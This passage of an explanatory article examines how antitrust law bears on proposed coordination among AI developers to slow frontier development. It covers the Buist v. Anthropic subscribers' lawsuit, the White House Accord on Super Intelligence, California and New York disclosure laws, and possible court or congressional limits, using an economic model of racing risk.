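That uncertainty matters because the department's antitrust division has had several leaders this year. Its acting head in April, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" for AI but would still pursue unlawful collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). In July, President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward later took charge of it.

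Firms also lack general guidance on which collaborations between competitors are usually safe under antitrust law. In December 2024 the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines that explained this. The antitrust agencies asked for advice on a replacement in early 2026 but had not published one by the summer.

### The dispute over a waiver

CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei asked the government to help companies discuss pacing, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would let executives discuss possible limits without the discussion itself becoming evidence against them, but it would not necessarily make an agreement on those limits lawful.

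Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He worries that established companies would use safety rules to keep out newcomers. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said existing laws could deal with dangerous products and contained no exception for AI.

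Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to sell safe products. He added that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Woodward also thought the existing rules were flexible enough and offered to meet any frontier lab with concerns.

Even Altman said that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption, but he was talking about starting work to give the public confidence in AI safety, which firms can do through evaluators and shared tests. Kanter's argument also works best for that kind of cooperation. It doesn't resolve Felstead's main concern, which is a promise to stop developing or releasing products. The disagreement over whether the law is adequate is therefore partly about what the firms want to do.

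Khan and Kanter may also underestimate the effect of competition on a single firm. A company might be willing to make its product safer only if its competitors did the same.

Critics of safety cooperation point out that rivals can use it to control each other. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes. For example, three leading firms might adopt a test that their own models already pass but that a start-up would need a year and $50 million to prepare for, even if the start-up posed no greater danger.

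An agreed slowdown could also be profitable even if nobody feared a disaster, because companies could cut research costs and charge the same subscription fees without losing customers to a faster rival. The firms in Gan's model gain from a common slowdown because it reduces a danger to all of them, but a cartel might choose a similar limit just to save money.

Gan argues that his model supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but says it doesn't prove that an exemption would be harmless. Under limits on research, customers would get more computing power from models of a given capability but wait longer for better models. Since his model has no prices, it can't show whether customers would be better or worse off overall.

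Felstead shares much of the suspicion of cartels but still wants a narrow waiver for safety agreements, with conditions to prevent collusion. These could forbid any discussion of prices or customers, let newcomers join on equal terms, and end the agreement on a fixed date unless a public agency renewed it. Firms would find it much harder to use such a waiver to keep out competitors than the broad exemption that Ferguson criticized.

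### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim in *Buist v. Anthropic* that the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement, and hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

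*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs build their case from public statements and press reports instead of leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also use his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, helped their argument on 15 September by confirming that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

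The alleged harm is that customers pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly. For example, if competition would have improved a $20-a-month service enough to make it worth $22, the plaintiffs would count the $2 difference as an overcharge. They concede that the slowdown has not yet affected the products on sale, because AI development takes months, but they say it has already changed the firms' decisions about investment and releases.

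The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). Asking for regulation is usually legal, since companies can generally lobby for a law even if it would reduce competition. Amodei's request for legislation is therefore legally safer than his proposal for coordination between firms.

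The case looks weak on the public evidence. Altman's firm commitment was to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit any company's speed, and the companies released many new models that autumn. These facts also suggest that the companies' public support for pacing had not changed the race much. But the plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had met regularly since July. If the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, they may find more specific promises.

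SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and send the claims against it to arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to separate the company's part of the case. That ruling didn't decide whether the companies had made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal. The court had scheduled its first case conference for 23 December.

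Whatever its outcome, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives against discussing the pace of development with competitors. It could also make public statements of support rarer or vaguer, and each firm would then find it harder to know what the others intend.

### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of all five leading developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip company Nvidia. Earlier that month he had dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

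The companies agreed to four layers of protection. Each will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, with attention to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An internal team will make sure these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator will examine them, and an independent committee of the company's board will oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

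The Accord includes the right firms and gives them a way to check safety controls, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Companies don't have to publish their audit results, so a firm that wants to know whether a rival is racing might learn nothing from even a thorough audit.

Gan argues that the Accord won't slow the race because it doesn't change what a firm gains by arriving early. If the audits led firms to do more safety research, they would offset part of the benefit by racing faster.

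In his model, if every firm doubled its safety research from 5% to 10% of its computing power, racing firms would raise their capability research from 50% to about 59%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 67.5%. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 5%.

This argument assumes that safety standards never stop a firm from developing its next model. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August suggests that they sometimes can, since the company's own framework required better safeguards first. If an auditor could halt training until a firm had fixed its controls, audits would slow any firm that failed them. Under the Accord, a company can carry on after a bad audit, although a board committee that had read it might hesitate.

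The companies said that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law. A law would make the controls compulsory and could add penalties, but firms that passed their audits would still be free to race. Until then, even the regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. A meeting about how to test for biological weapons is probably safe, but one about how long to delay the next model would raise the same problem as the subscribers' lawsuit.

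### What state laws require

State laws already impose some duties on several rivals at once. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

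New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws prevent a large company from gaining an advantage by not reporting incidents that its competitors have to disclose. Neither law limits how fast companies can develop models, requires a waiting period between models or sets a minimum share of computing power for safety research.

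California requires developers to follow their own frameworks, which makes their promises more credible, but each company decides what to promise. One might promise to stop if a model reaches a certain ability, while another promises only to increase monitoring. The more careful company may therefore have the stricter legal duty. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could drop a pledge to pause shortly before keeping it became expensive.

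The internal risk summaries could help the state notice a danger before a model's release. They do less to reassure competitors, who don't automatically see them. The penalties are also relatively small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, whereas a month's delay costs a firm about $5 billion in Gan's example. The fines may be large enough to make companies file their reports, but similar fines would do little to enforce a limit on how fast they develop AI.

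### Rules from courts and Congress

A court could bind all the leading firms without any agreement between them. On 12 November, nonprofit groups including Public Citizen asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

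Other plaintiffs have sued only OpenAI. Florida asked a judge in September to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight more states sued to block it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the systems are aligned with human values. If only OpenAI had to stop, its rivals could keep racing. In Gan's model, one firm's restraint achieves less than a third of the benefit of a common rule. An OpenAI spokesperson asked for policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company".

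The nonprofits' suit avoids that problem, but a judge would have to decide what counts as developing a more advanced model and keep checking five companies' training runs. Courts can appoint experts to help, though a specialized agency would be better at adjusting the limits as the technology changed.

Congress could require developers to stop or wait under specified conditions and put an agency in charge of the rules. Felstead thinks this would largely solve the antitrust problem, because firms that obey a binding law are not conspiring with each other. The law could also provide for inspections and penalties, which are legally risky for firms to include in a voluntary agreement.

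Amodei's proposed waiting period shows how a rule that binds every developer would affect the race. Suppose one developer finishes a model in January and its rival finishes an equally good one in March. If both have to wait 75 days before using their models to build better ones, the leader stays two months ahead. If only the leader has to wait, the rival can start building first.

Firms might still try to avoid the rule. A developer could describe a much stronger model as a minor update, or use the waiting period to prepare everything else for its next training run. The law would need a clear test for what counts as a new model, and inspectors would need access to unreleased models. Without these safeguards, the rule would increase the advantage of racing in secret, because honest rivals would be waiting.

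The design would also determine whether Ferguson's fear of a moat came true. A waiting period that applied only to models near the frontier would mostly restrain the leaders and let smaller companies catch up. An expensive license for every developer would do the opposite. A limit based on each company's current computing power could also be unfair, because it would preserve the advantage of whoever had bought the most chips before the law passed.

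The objection that domestic limits would help foreign firms depends on those firms being close enough to take the lead and continuing at full speed. The Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale partly because it fears losing ground to China, according to Hindustan Times. If both conditions hold, they are a reason to keep a domestic limit short, restrict foreign access to American technology, or seek an international agreement. A rule that binds all American firms equally would still prevent any of them from using the delay to overtake another, as long as they all obeyed it.
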